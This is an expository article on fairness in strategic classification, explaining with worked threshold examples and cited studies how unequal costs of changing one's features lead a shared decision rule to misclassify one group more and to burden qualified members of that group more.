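# Fairness interventions in strategic classification: equal effort and group welfare when groups face different costs

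## What is strategic classification, and why do costs differ between groups?

Strategic classification is the area of machine learning theory that studies decision rules when people know the rule and change their data in response. A bank lends to applicants above a certain credit score, so applicants try to raise their scores. A university admits students based on exam results, so families pay for coaching. The institution that publishes the rule, here called the decision maker, wants to accept the qualified and reject everyone else. Researchers first studied how it could stay accurate while people adapted.

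Researchers began to consider social groups later. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) traces this work to two papers that appeared independently at the same conference in January 2019. Both started by observing that changing one's data costs some people more than others. A rule that treats every applicant identically can therefore reject qualified people in the high-cost group and make other qualified people in that group bear higher costs for the same result. Researchers have since proposed subsidies, separate thresholds and constraints on selection rates, but not all of these help the people they target.

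### The game

The standard model comes from Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*. Their opening example is a school that notices how well the number of books in a household predicts a child's success. The school could use that number in admissions, except that books are cheap, and parents who hear about the rule can fill an attic with books nobody reads. The model turns this into a game with a fixed order of moves:

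1. The decision maker publishes a rule and commits to it. It knows what changes of features (the recorded facts about a person) cost people, but it cannot see anyone's original features.
2. Each person sees the rule.
3. Each person presents the features that give the highest value of acceptance minus the cost of getting there. This choice is the person's best response.
4. The decision maker applies the rule to the features people present.

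Economists call a game in which one side commits first a Stackelberg game. With acceptance worth 1, the best response is simple. People whom the rule already accepts stay where they are. People whom it would reject move to the cheapest features that win acceptance, provided the move costs less than 1. Everyone else stays put, since a move that fails to change the decision is money wasted. (Hardt and colleagues code the two decisions as −1 and +1, which makes acceptance worth 2 in their paper. Later authors mostly rescale it to 1.)

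The decision maker can accept an unqualified person, which is a false positive, or reject a qualified one, which is a false negative. In the model, whether a person is qualified depends on their original features. One kind of error can matter more than the other. For example, a lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan should set a higher threshold, the score at or above which it accepts applicants. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains this for decision rules in general.

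The model relies on the strong assumption that applicants know the rule exactly. Podimata points out that they seldom do, and that groups also differ in how they understand the rule.

### Manipulation and improvement

Manipulation, or gaming, changes a person's features without changing their true qualification. Filling an attic with unread books, for example, doesn't make a child more able. Improvement changes the features and raises the qualification too. Podimata illustrates the difference with credit scores. Opening more cards may raise a score without making the borrower more likely to repay, whereas paying off debt raises the score and makes the borrower a better risk.

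Telling gaming from improvement is a causal question. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, imagine a software company that screens job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects, which leads applicants to contribute more. If engineers contribute because they are already skilled, the company learns nothing new from the extra contributions. If contributing builds skill, the extra work makes applicants better engineers. They define a rule's improvement as the average true qualification after people respond, minus the average before. They prove that designing rules that produce positive improvement is as hard as working out the causal structure behind the data.

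Manipulation in this sense does not imply dishonesty, and qualified people do it too. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, note that creditworthy Americans routinely open credit lines to improve their credit scores. The basic model counts every change in a person's features as manipulation. That fits buying books and leaving them unread better than it fits preparing for an exam, since some of the preparation time goes into learning mathematics.

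### When everyone faces the same cost

Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, those at 0.5 or above are qualified, and raising a score costs 4 per unit. Acceptance is worth 1, so nobody will raise their score by more than 0.25. If the decision maker sets the threshold at 0.5, everyone who starts at 0.25 or higher gets in, and a quarter of all applicants are false positives.

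The remedy is to move the threshold up by exactly what people can afford, to 0.75. Someone who starts at 0.5 can just reach it. Someone who starts at 0.49 would have to pay 0.26 × 4 = 1.04 for a prize worth 1, and stays home. The decision maker now accepts the qualified and nobody else. The bill goes to qualified people between 0.5 and 0.75: an applicant at 0.6 pays 0.6 for an acceptance that would cost nothing in a world without manipulation. (Milli and colleagues call the average of such costs over all qualified people the social burden.)

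Hardt and colleagues proved a much more general version of this. Their main result covers separable costs, which have the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)},

where x is the person's starting point and y the features they end up with. The cost of a move is the price of the destination less whatever the starting point already contributes, in the way that a household with 50 books pays only for the next 50 to reach 100. Under such costs the only thing that matters about a published rule is its cheapest accepted point, because everyone who moves will move there or somewhere equally cheap. The decision maker therefore loses nothing by replacing a complicated rule with a single threshold on the cost scale. To find the threshold, the algorithm takes a sample of people whose qualifications the decision maker knows, works out how far each could afford to climb, tries the resulting points as thresholds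 and keeps the one with the fewest errors. With enough data its accuracy comes as close as one likes to the best that any rule could achieve once people respond.

Under that guarantee, manipulation can be undone completely in the one-score example, but not necessarily when there are several features. The best achievable accuracy may then fall well short of perfect, because people who differ only in something that costs nothing to change look alike under any rule.

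The theorem also requires the decision maker to know the cost function, though some error is tolerable. On review-spam data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues deliberately used somewhat inaccurate costs and still beat a standard classifier when only a little gaming took place. For costs with no helpful structure, they showed that even approximating the best rule closely is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that no efficient method finds even a locally optimal rule unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal.

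For questions of fairness, though, the assumption that matters most is that everybody shares one cost function.

### What the cost stands for

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, dropped that assumption. They read "cost" broadly, as economists who study signalling do: money, time, information, risk, anything a person gives up to present better features. A person in their account makes the change when

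v(accepted) − u(c) ≥ v(rejected),

where v is the value the person places on each outcome, c is the expense, and u translates the expense into how much it hurts. Groups can differ in any of the three. Two families may receive the same invoice from a tutor, and the family with less money gives up more to pay it. Dividing everything by the value of acceptance folds these differences into one number, the cost relative to a prize worth 1. This is convenient, but it hides whether a group faces a high cost because the change is expensive or because acceptance is worth less to its members, and a subsidy answers only the former complaint directly.

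Hu and colleagues rely on the example of test preparation. According to *Exam ready* (2025), a review by the Washington think tank Brookings, self-guided commercial courses for the SAT and ACT, the two American college entrance exams, cost $159 to $397, and one large company charges $175 to $364 an hour for private tutoring. In a 2012 national survey of high-school juniors, 69% of students in the top fifth by socioeconomic status had prepared for an exam, taken one, or both, compared with just under half in each of the bottom three fifths.

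Price is only one barrier to test preparation. Brookings describes a randomised trial in which students received free access to an online ACT course, and over half of them never opened it. This could be because the time required was a greater burden than the fee would have been, or because they doubted the benefit. Information also matters. ACT (2021), the company behind the exam, links the lower uptake of preparation among students whose parents did not attend college to a lack of conversations at home about applying, a lack of money, or both.

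Policy can also change these costs. Some American states require every pupil to sit a college entrance exam in school, which removes the fee, the registration and the trip to a test centre. Bell and Kim (2025), in *The Effect of College Entrance Exam Policies on Test Preparation and Tutoring Services*, compared these states with others and estimated that the mandates increased the number of tutoring centres by 16%. The effect at least doubled from the poorest third of counties to the middle third, and again from the middle third to the richest. Bell and Kim counted businesses rather than pupils, so they cannot say who enrolled, but the pattern suggests that better-off families bought more tutoring when the exam became free for everybody.

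Brookings judges coaching's effects on scores to be modest. It reports that students who spent at least six hours on a free SAT course scored 21 points higher (out of 1600) than those who did not use it. No rigorous study has tested expensive private tutoring.

Credit scores are a second example, though the evidence on costs is thinner. Hu and colleagues observe that a lender that rewards existing lines of credit encourages those who can to apply for more. An applicant whom card issuers already refuse has no easy way to add one.

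### Two groups and a running example

Hu and colleagues call the group with lower costs A and the group with higher costs B, and they assume that every upward move costs a member of B at least as much as it costs a member of A:

c_A(y) − c_A(x) ≤ c_B(y) − c_B(x) whenever y is at least as high as x in every feature.

This condition is strong because it means B can change no feature at lower cost than A, and that everyone in a group has the same costs, so rich members of B face the same costs as poor ones. It looks reasonable for groups that differ in income. For race, the data are mixed. In the 2012 survey, Black and white students had prepared for or taken an exam at nearly the same rate (56% and 55%), while the rate for Hispanic students was 47%. ACT reports that Black and Hispanic students on average do more preparation than white students. Anyone who applies the model has to show that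 the cost ordering holds for the groups and features in question.

The one-group example above extends easily. Group A keeps its cost of 4 per unit of score, and group B pays 8.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants | one half | one half |
| Original scores | uniform on 0 to 1 | uniform on 0 to 1 |
| Qualified at | 0.5 or above | 0.5 or above |
| Cost per unit of score | 4 | 8 |
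| Largest affordable rise | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Threshold that would sort this group perfectly | 0.75 | 0.625 |

The groups are equally able and face the same standard, so any difference in their outcomes comes from cost alone. The two-to-one ratio keeps the arithmetic simple and is not based on an estimate.

The literature on such groups often uses two fairness metrics. Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates across groups. Equal opportunity requires equal acceptance rates among the qualified, so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one regardless of group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity because they saw two flaws in demographic parity. A decision maker can satisfy parity by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, and where the groups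 differ in their share of qualified people, a perfectly accurate rule violates parity. In the running example, half of each group is qualified, so a perfectly accurate rule would satisfy both metrics.

Neither metric includes the cost of reaching the threshold. For example, two qualified applicants may both start at 0.65 when the threshold is 0.7. Reaching it costs the applicant in group A 0.2 and the applicant in group B 0.4, but both metrics count each of them as one qualified person accepted.

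The guarantee that holds under a common cost function fails in the last row of the table. An applicant from group A who presents a score of 0.75 may have started as low as 0.5, while one from group B who presents the same score started at 0.625 or higher. A separate threshold for each group could account for this difference, but Hu and colleagues assume that the decision maker cannot set one, because group membership is often a legally protected characteristic. Any single threshold will misclassify some applicants, and the errors will favour group A.

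## Who is wrongly accepted and rejected when one rule meets unequal costs?

When both groups in the running example face the same threshold, the decision maker accepts some unqualified members of group A, rejects some qualified members of group B, or both. Hu and colleagues proved that this holds for every sensible rule based on a single score, regardless of how the scores are distributed or how the decision maker weighs the two kinds of error.

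### Why the errors run in one direction

Let c_A and c_B be the two groups' cost scales, as before, and let τ_A and τ_B be the original scores at which members of each group count as qualified. Someone who starts exactly at τ_A will spend up to 1, so the highest score they can present is

σ_A = c_A⁻¹(c_A(τ_A) + 1).

This threshold classifies everyone in group A correctly, and the same formula with B's costs gives σ_B. In the running example, the two thresholds are 0.75 and 0.625.

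Hu and colleagues assume that τ_B is no higher than τ_A. Together with the cost condition, this means σ_B is no higher than σ_A. Moving from τ_A to σ_A costs a member of A exactly 1, so it costs a member of B at least 1. A member of B who starts at τ_B has at least as far to go, so reaching σ_A also costs them at least 1. σ_B is the farthest point they can reach at a cost of 1, so it can't be beyond σ_A.

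The decision maker has no reason to set a threshold outside this range. If the threshold is below σ_B, raising it to σ_B keeps out unqualified people from both groups and no qualified people. If it is above σ_A, lowering it to σ_A lets in qualified people from both groups and nobody else. Inside the range, every increase keeps out more unqualified members of A but also more qualified members of B.

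For a shared threshold σ, the lowest starting score from which a member of A can succeed is ℓ_A(σ) = c_A⁻¹(c_A(σ) − 1), and likewise for B. The decision maker's total penalty is

C_FP · p_A · P_A[ℓ_A(σ) ≤ x < τ_A] + C_FN · p_B · P_B[τ_B ≤ x < ℓ_B(σ)],

where p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of all applicants, P_A and P_B are probabilities within each group, and C_FP and C_FN are the penalties for a false positive and a false negative. The formula needs no term for qualified members of A or unqualified members of B, because the rule gets all of them right.

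| Shared threshold | Group A gets in from | Group B gets in from | Unqualified A members accepted | Qualified B members rejected | Errors among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 12.5% of A | none | 6.25% |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.575 | 5% of A | 7.5% of B | 6.25% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.625 | none | 12.5% of B | 6.25% |

Half of group B is qualified, so the 12.5% in the last row is a quarter of its qualified members.

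### Which threshold the decision maker picks

The last column of the table is constant, so a decision maker who only counts errors has no preference between the three thresholds, or any others in the range. But the choice matters to the groups, because every qualified person is accepted at 0.625, while a quarter of the qualified people in B are rejected at 0.75.

Small changes to the example break the tie and move the best threshold to one end of the range. If accepting an unqualified person is worse than rejecting a qualified one, as it may be for a lender, the best threshold is 0.75. It is also 0.75 if group B makes up only a fifth of applicants, because that threshold misclassifies 2.5% of all applicants, while 0.625 misclassifies 10%. All of the errors at 0.75 fall on group B.

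If A is the small group, the same reasoning leads to 0.625, and all the errors fall on A. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) contains an example in which a single deterministic rule puts a minority at a disadvantage whether its costs are higher or lower than the majority's. However, fairness there means equal accuracy. In the running example, a low-cost minority has lower accuracy because some of its members are wrongly accepted, and few of its members would object to that.

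The shape of the cost scale can also decide the matter. Hu and colleagues take two equally large groups with uniform scores, equal penalties and proportional costs, so that c_A is a fixed fraction of c_B. They show that:

- if costs are strictly concave (each further point is cheaper than the last), the decision maker picks σ_B;
- if costs are strictly convex (each further point is dearer), it picks σ_A;
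- if costs are linear, as in the running example, it is indifferent.

This is because a slight increase in the threshold raises each group's cut-off starting score by c′(σ)/c′(ℓ) times that increase, where c′(σ) is the slope of the cost scale at the threshold and c′(ℓ) is its slope at that group's cut-off. B's cut-off is always higher than A's. When costs are concave, the slope is smaller at B's cut-off than at A's, so B's cut-off rises faster and the stricter rule adds more errors in B than it removes in A. Convex costs have the opposite effect.

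Two numerical examples show the effect. In both, moving up the whole scale still costs 4 for A and 8 for B, but the costs are no longer linear. With the convex costs 4x² and 8x², the perfect thresholds are 0.612 for B and 0.707 for A. The lower threshold wrongly accepts 14.6% of A and the higher one wrongly rejects 11.2% of B, so the decision maker picks the higher. With the concave costs 4√x and 8√x, the perfect thresholds are 0.692 for B and 0.916 for A. The lower threshold now wrongly accepts 16.1% of A and the higher one wrongly rejects 19.2% of B, so the decision maker picks the lower.

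This hurts group B wherever scores are hardest to raise near the top of the scale, which seems plausible for exams. Hu and colleagues don't estimate the shape of any real cost function, but they show that subsidizing B's costs can backfire, because the decision maker may respond with a stricter threshold.

### Rules with several features

Most real decisions use more than one feature. Hu and colleagues extend the analysis to rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a bar. They assume that each feature has a constant cost per unit and that every feature costs group B at least as much as group A. Applicants then put all their effort into the feature that adds the most weighted points per unit of cost. A rule that sorts one group perfectly uses the same weights that determine true qualification, but raises the bar by the most points a member of that group can gain at a cost of 1.

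For example, suppose that applicants are qualified if the average of their exam score and their grades is at least 0.5. Raising the exam score costs 4 per unit for A and 12 for B, and raising grades costs 10 for both. Under the same rule, members of A will work on the exam and can raise their average by 0.125, while members of B will work on their grades and can raise it by only 0.05. The bar that classifies everyone correctly is therefore 0.625 for A and 0.55 for B, leaving aside people whose features are already near the maximum.

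Hu and colleagues conclude that with several features, too, every sensible rule makes no false negatives in A and no false positives in B. Their argument for group A is sound because a decision maker can add the region that is perfect for A to any rule, which then accepts every qualified member of A and no additional unqualified people. For group B, they rely only on "an analogous argument". That argument can fail because tightening a rule may force qualified people to satisfy two demands at once, which can cost more than satisfying either alone.

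A small counterexample shows this. Let people be qualified if exam score plus grades is at least 1. Grades cost both groups 10 per unit, and exam points cost A 1 and B 5. There are three applicants:

| Applicant | Exam | Grades | Qualified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Group B | 0.45 | 0.53 | no |
| Group A | 0.5 | 0.45 | no |

A rule that ignores the exam and requires grades of 0.59 accepts both members of B and rejects the member of A. Its only error is a false positive in group B. Any rule that accepts the qualified member of B but not the unqualified one must reward exam points, and the applicant from A can gain enough of them to be accepted too. If that applicant represents many people, ignoring the exam is the best available policy. The one-directional result holds for a single score, but with several features a decision maker may choose to ignore those that A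 can easily change, and some of the resulting errors can favour B.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The decision maker has to know each group's costs. If it believes that A's cost is 3 per unit when the true cost is 4, it will think that 0.833 is the perfect threshold for A. At that threshold it rejects qualified members of A who start between 0.5 and 0.583, which the theorem rules out when the decision maker has the right costs. With one score, the damage grows with the size of the mistake. With several features, it can be much worse. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove that for any two different cost functions of a common type, there is a population on which a rule that is perfect under one does no better than guessing under the other. That population is a worst case built for the proof. They suggest choosing the rule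 whose worst result across all plausible costs is least bad.

Costs also vary within groups. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) gives the example of students retaking the SAT, where a college can't know how many attempts each student's circumstances allow. Suppose half of group B has a cost of 4 per unit and the other half has a cost of 12, keeping the average at 8. At a threshold of 0.7, people in the lower-cost half are accepted if they start at 0.45 or above, while those in the higher-cost half must start at 0.617 or above. Group B now has false positives as well as false negatives. The errors favour people with low costs, and they favour group A only to the extent that group membership correlates with cost.

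The restriction to one rule does the most work, since separate thresholds would remove every error in the running example.

Exact best responses are harder to defend. If people behaved as the model assumes, everyone who moved would land exactly on the threshold, leaving no scores just below it. In the running example, with a threshold of 0.75, nobody would score between 0.625 and 0.75. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, looked for this pattern in earlier data. Lenders in 2003 commonly required a credit score of 620 for their best rates, yet the distribution of scores that year shows no jump at 620. Scores on New York's high-school exit exams did jump at the pass mark, but this was because teachers adjusted grades, and the jump disappeared after the state reformed grading.

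Jagadeesan and colleagues also compare the standard model with a broad class of alternatives for a single score, in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and nobody loses when the threshold falls. The standard model leads to the highest threshold in the class, and so the highest social burden. A decision maker who assumes perfect gaming therefore asks too much of qualified people if some applicants don't respond. The direction of errors also becomes less certain, because qualified members of A who don't respond will miss the threshold, and unqualified members of B who do respond will reach it if the best threshold falls below 0.625.

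People can misjudge how to respond to a rule even when they know it. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, asked 100 Americans to advise a relative on how to divide ten hours between parts of a college application, and showed them a chart of how much each part counted. With two equally weighted parts, 21 of 27 participants found the best division. With four unequally weighted parts, only 1 of 24 did, and on average this group gave the most important part about four hours too few. The task was hypothetical and everyone faced the same costs, so the study can't show whether disadvantaged applicants misjudge rules more often.

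The last assumption is that B's true threshold is no higher than A's. Hu and colleagues justify it by noting that disadvantage can lower test scores before anyone pays for coaching, so a given score may indicate more ability in B. The result can still hold if B's true threshold is somewhat higher than A's. In the running example, B's true threshold could rise from 0.5 to 0.625 before B's perfect threshold exceeded A's. Beyond that point the errors reverse, and a shared threshold accepts unqualified members of B or rejects qualified members of A.

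In admissions, the evidence suggests that thresholds are about equal. Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025) studied records from several of the most selective American colleges and found that SAT and ACT scores do not underpredict the first-year grades of less advantaged students. This fits the assumption of equal thresholds but is harder to reconcile with the rest of the model. If richer students had bought much of their score without learning anything, poorer students with the same score should get better grades than the score predicts. Perhaps coaching raises scores only a little, as Brookings concluded, or something else offsets its effect. The students in the study are also unusual, because these colleges had admitted all of them.

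In lending, the assumption fails for some groups. The Federal Reserve reported in 2007 that Black borrowers and people in lower-income neighbourhoods had more bad loan outcomes than their credit scores predicted, while recent immigrants had fewer, according to passages quoted in the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper. The assumption therefore looks safe for recent immigrants. For the other two groups, a lender could argue that the true threshold is higher, and the result would then depend on whether the difference in costs outweighs the difference in thresholds.

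### When groups know different things about the rule

Groups can have different outcomes even if their costs are identical. Suppose group B in the running example has the same cost of 4 as group A, the threshold is 0.75, and nobody in B knows that a higher score would help. Members of B are then accepted only if they start at 0.75 or above, and the rule rejects half of the group's qualified members. That is twice the loss that the difference in costs produced, and a subsidy would not reduce it.

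Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2021), in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, model a less extreme version, in which people infer the rule from their peers. Their setting differs from the one above in two ways. The decision maker assigns a score instead of a yes or no, and changing a feature can alter a person's true quality. It unfolds as follows:

1. The decision maker chooses a weight for each feature but doesn't publish the weights.
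2. Early applicants from each group submit their original features and receive scores.
3. Later applicants see the features and scores of people in their own group, and work out the weights that best explain them.
4. They change their features according to those estimated weights and their costs.

People can learn the weight of a feature only if it varies among their peers. If everyone you know has a salaried job, you can't learn from their scores how the rule treats irregular income. In the model, people assume that features they can't learn about don't count, and put no effort into them.

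A decision maker that wants to raise the true quality of both groups as much as possible may not use the weights that describe quality best. In one example with three features, the accurate weights are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. One group can learn about the first and third features, and the other about the second and third. The accurate weights produce a total improvement of 1.11, while equal weights produce 1.15 because both groups respond to the third feature.

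When the groups face equal costs, the difference between their improvements is at most the distance between the parts of the accurate rule that each group can see. Bechavod and colleagues call this distance the information overlap proxy, although a larger number means less overlap. The difference is greatest when one group sees the whole rule and the other sees none of it.

A group's true quality can even fall. In one example with two features, only the second affects quality. The decision maker puts a negative weight on the first feature because the other group improves in response. The affected group can see only the first feature, so its members lower it. The least costly way for them to do this also lowers the second feature, which reduces their quality. Unequal information alone isn't enough to cause this. Bechavod and colleagues prove that no group's true quality falls if the groups'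 costs are proportional, as they are in the running example, or if the parts of the rule they can see don't overlap.

The researchers tested the model on credit records from Taiwan and on American census data, with equal costs for everyone. No group got worse, but the gaps in improvement varied widely. On a scale where each group's improvement could be at most 1, the gap was 0.05 between education groups in the Taiwanese data and 0.66 between people from Western and other countries in the American data. These results come from simulations, which assumed that people learn from others of similar age, education, marital status or origin. The researchers did not ask the people in the data what they knew.

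In *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026), a person's response also depends on their peers, because people copy accepted peers who resemble them, expecting similar treatment.

Unequal costs and poor information can also interact. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) considers groups that differ in cost but see the rule's weights with equal noise. People who treat the noisy weights as exact put effort into the wrong things, and those with low costs put in the most. Suppose there is a single feature with weight 1, and changing it by x costs group A 2x² and group B 4x². A's average net gain then exceeds B's by (1 − s²)/16, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. The gap closes at s = 1, and A is worse off than B when s is larger.

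That equality is a poor one, because neither group gains anything on average at s = 1. Avasarala and colleagues acknowledge that both groups do best when they can see the rule clearly. When people properly weigh the blurred view against their prior beliefs, their excess effort is bounded, and the gap is often smallest when the decision maker reveals part of the rule. The decision maker would need to know a lot about people's beliefs to work out how much to reveal.

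## How should the harm to each group be measured?

Error rates count the people a rule wrongly rejects, but not the effort others spend to be accepted. Several measures include that effort. All of them show that a higher threshold hurts both groups, but only some show that it widens the gap between them.

### What each measure counts

Let b(x, σ) be the lowest cost at which someone who starts at x can reach the threshold σ. For people who already meet the threshold, it is zero. Milli and colleagues define a group's social burden as the average of this cost over its qualified members:

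burden_g(σ) = E[b_g(x, σ) | qualified, group g],

where g is A or B and E stands for the average. The social gap is burden_B − burden_A.

The burden combines costs that people incur with hypothetical costs that keep them out, as Milli and colleagues explain in an earlier draft of their paper. For example, if acceptance would cost a qualified person 3, they won't try and the rule will reject them, but the 3 still goes into the average.

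The average utility of the qualified counts only what people end up with:

utility_g(σ) = E[max{0, 1 − b_g(x, σ)} | qualified, group g].

Someone who can get in for 0.3 has a utility of 0.7. Someone whose cost exceeds 1 stays put and has a utility of 0. Group welfare is the same average over the whole group, including its unqualified members:

welfare_g(σ) = E[max{0, 1 − b_g(x, σ)} | group g].

| Measure | Whom it counts | What it assumes about behaviour |
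|---|---|---|
| Social burden and social gap | The qualified | Nothing |
| Average utility of the qualified | The qualified | Everyone best responds |
| Group welfare | Everyone | Everyone best responds |

Milli and colleagues prefer the social burden because they doubt that people best respond. Suppose the threshold in the running example is 0.75 and nobody in either group changes their score. Half of each group's qualified members get in, so both groups have an average utility of 0.5. The utility formula, which assumes best responses, gives 0.75 for A and 0.625 for B. The social gap is 0.25 whether or not people best respond, because reaching the threshold costs B twice as much.

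Some measures of harm leave out unqualified people because acceptance can harm them, as when a borrower takes out a loan and then defaults. Group welfare doesn't account for this harm, since it counts every acceptance as worth 1.

### Why accuracy raises the burden

Milli and colleagues prove that a decision maker can't become more accurate than the best non-strategic rule (the one it would use if nobody responded) without raising the social burden. In their model, each person's features imply some likelihood of being qualified. Moving to features with a higher likelihood costs something, and moving to a lower one is free. The proof has three steps:

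1. As with separable costs, only the cheapest accepted features matter, so every rule works like a threshold, in this case on likelihood.
2. If nobody responded, the most accurate threshold would be 0.5. Once people respond, a threshold below 0.5 accepts everyone that 0.5 would accept, and any additional people are more likely to be unqualified than qualified. A rule that beats 0.5 must therefore have a higher threshold.
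3. Raising the threshold never makes acceptance cheaper for anyone. If it changes the rule's accuracy, it must also shut out some people who used to get in, and their cost rises. Everyone in the model has some chance of being qualified, so the average cost for qualified people rises too.

In the running example, a threshold of 0.5 imposes no burden, but the decision maker wrongly accepts 25% of A and 12.5% of B. Raising the threshold to 0.625 cuts errors from 18.75% of all applicants to 6.25%, and creates a burden of 0.0625 for A and 0.125 for B. Raising it again to 0.75 leaves the error rate unchanged but quadruples both burdens. A decision maker that is indifferent between these two higher thresholds could therefore spare both groups much of the burden by choosing 0.625.

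Usually the choice is harder. Milli and colleagues suggest that decision makers should often choose a threshold between the non-strategic one and the most accurate one. They give the example of an aid organisation that uses an algorithm to allocate help after a disaster. People in need may find it very hard to change their features, so a high threshold would be cruel, but false positives use up resources that others need.

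They also consider Nash equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Several thresholds can be equilibria, and the highest is the one a decision maker would commit to in the standard game. If everyone in the running example belonged to group A, the equilibrium thresholds would run from 0.625 to 0.75. At 0.625, half of the people who raised their scores are qualified, so the decision maker has no reason to start rejecting them. The burden at this threshold is a quarter of what it is at 0.75, but the decision maker wrongly accepts 12.5% of applicants.

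### When a higher threshold widens the social gap

Groups can have different burdens even if their costs are identical. Milli and colleagues imagine an employer that counts grammatical errors in job applications. Careless applicants make more errors, but so do careful applicants who aren't native speakers. Qualified non-native speakers therefore look less promising than equally qualified native speakers.

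To make this precise, let F_g(l) be the share of a group's qualified members whose likelihood is l or lower. Group B is disadvantaged in features if F_B(l) is greater than F_A(l) at every l between 0 and 1. If raising one's likelihood costs α per unit, the social gap at a threshold τ is

gap(τ) = α ∫₀^τ [F_B(l) − F_A(l)] dl.

This gap is α times the area between the two curves up to the threshold. Raising the threshold increases the cost for every qualified person below it, and a larger share of B's qualified members are below it, so the gap grows. Milli and colleagues prove the same result for a wider class of costs, including differentiable separable ones.

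Their second result covers groups that differ only in cost. If the groups' qualified members have the same features, but every change costs B κ times as much as A, then

gap(τ) = (κ − 1) · burden_A(τ).

A's burden never falls as the threshold rises, so neither does the gap between the groups' burdens. In the running example, κ is 2, so B's burden is always twice A's and the gap equals A's burden. Raising the threshold can therefore widen the gap in absolute terms, but it doesn't change the ratio.

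The result depends on costs being proportional. It isn't enough that every change costs B at least as much as A. Suppose the groups have the same costs, except that any increase costs members of B at least 0.5 because the only course available to them is a long one. For a qualified person who starts at 0.6, reaching a threshold of 0.65 costs 0.2 in group A and 0.5 in group B, while reaching 0.75 costs 0.6 in either group. If all qualified people start at 0.6, raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.75 therefore eliminates the gap.

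Milli and colleagues give two reasons to worry about a large social gap. Qualified members of B may not apply, and those who get in may start out behind because of what they paid, for example if they have student loans to repay.

### The credit-score study

Milli and colleagues illustrated their results with 301,536 American credit scores from the Federal Reserve's 2007 report to Congress. They put the scores on a scale of 0 to 100 and treated white borrowers as group A and Black borrowers as group B. A borrower counted as unqualified if they fell at least 90 days behind on a debt during the following 18 to 24 months.

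Among borrowers who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. At every score, the share of Black borrowers at or below it was at least as high as the share of white borrowers. Black borrowers were therefore disadvantaged in features.

Milli and colleagues assumed borrowers' costs rather than measuring them. They set the cost of each additional point at α and tried several values. For every value, the social gap grew as the threshold rose, and it grew faster when α was larger. They then assumed that points cost Black borrowers more, which made the gap grow faster still. They consider this assumption plausible because the racial wage gap makes it harder for Black borrowers to raise their scores by reducing debt.

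Once the score distributions are known, the formulas guarantee these results. Doubling α, for example, simply doubles the gap at every threshold. Milli and colleagues note that their theorems don't strictly cover groups that differ in both features and costs, but with linear costs the gap is just the sum of two parts:

gap(τ) = α ∫₀^τ [F_B(l) − F_A(l)] dl + (κ − 1) α ∫₀^τ F_B(l) dl.

Both parts grow with the threshold. The study is therefore good evidence that creditworthy Black borrowers had lower scores, but it can't show how much it would have cost them to raise their scores, or whether each point would have cost them more than it cost white borrowers. The recorded scores may also already reflect some manipulation, whereas the theory is about scores before anyone responds to the threshold.

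### Where the measures disagree

In the running example, the three measures give different accounts of what happens to the gap between the groups as the shared threshold rises:

| Shared threshold | Social burden (A, B) | Gap | Average utility of the qualified (A, B) | Gap | Group welfare (A, B) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 0.0625, 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.9375, 0.875 | 0.0625 | 0.5, 0.4375 | 0.0625 |
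| 0.75 | 0.25, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75, 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.375, 0.3125 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 0.25, 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125, 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 1 quadruples the social gap but doesn't change the gap in the average utility of the qualified. No sensible decision maker would set the threshold at 1, which shuts out half of A's qualified members and three quarters of B's, but the example makes the difference between the two measures obvious.

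This is because a person can't lose more than the acceptance is worth. The average utility of the qualified can be rewritten as

utility_g(σ) = 1 − E[min{1, b_g(x, σ)} | qualified, group g],

so it is 1 minus a version of the social burden in which no individual's cost counts for more than 1. At a threshold of 1, a member of B who starts at 0.5 would have to pay 4 to get in. The social burden includes all 4, but the person stays put and loses an acceptance worth 1.

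Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the gap in utility doesn't have to grow with the threshold. It can shrink. If people could raise their scores above 1 and the threshold were 1.25, nobody in either group would gain anything by applying. The gap in utility would be zero, but the social gap would be 2.

The result changes again if we compare ratios instead of differences. B's social burden is twice A's at every threshold in the table, so by this measure the burden does not become more unequal as the threshold rises. Group welfare does, with A's 14% higher than B's at a threshold of 0.625, 20% higher at 0.75 and 100% higher at 1.

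The social burden is best understood as a measure of how hard it is for qualified people to be accepted. It suits cases where nobody knows how people will respond. When the threshold is out of reach for many of them, it overstates how much worse off they are. The average utility of qualified people is a better measure of that harm.

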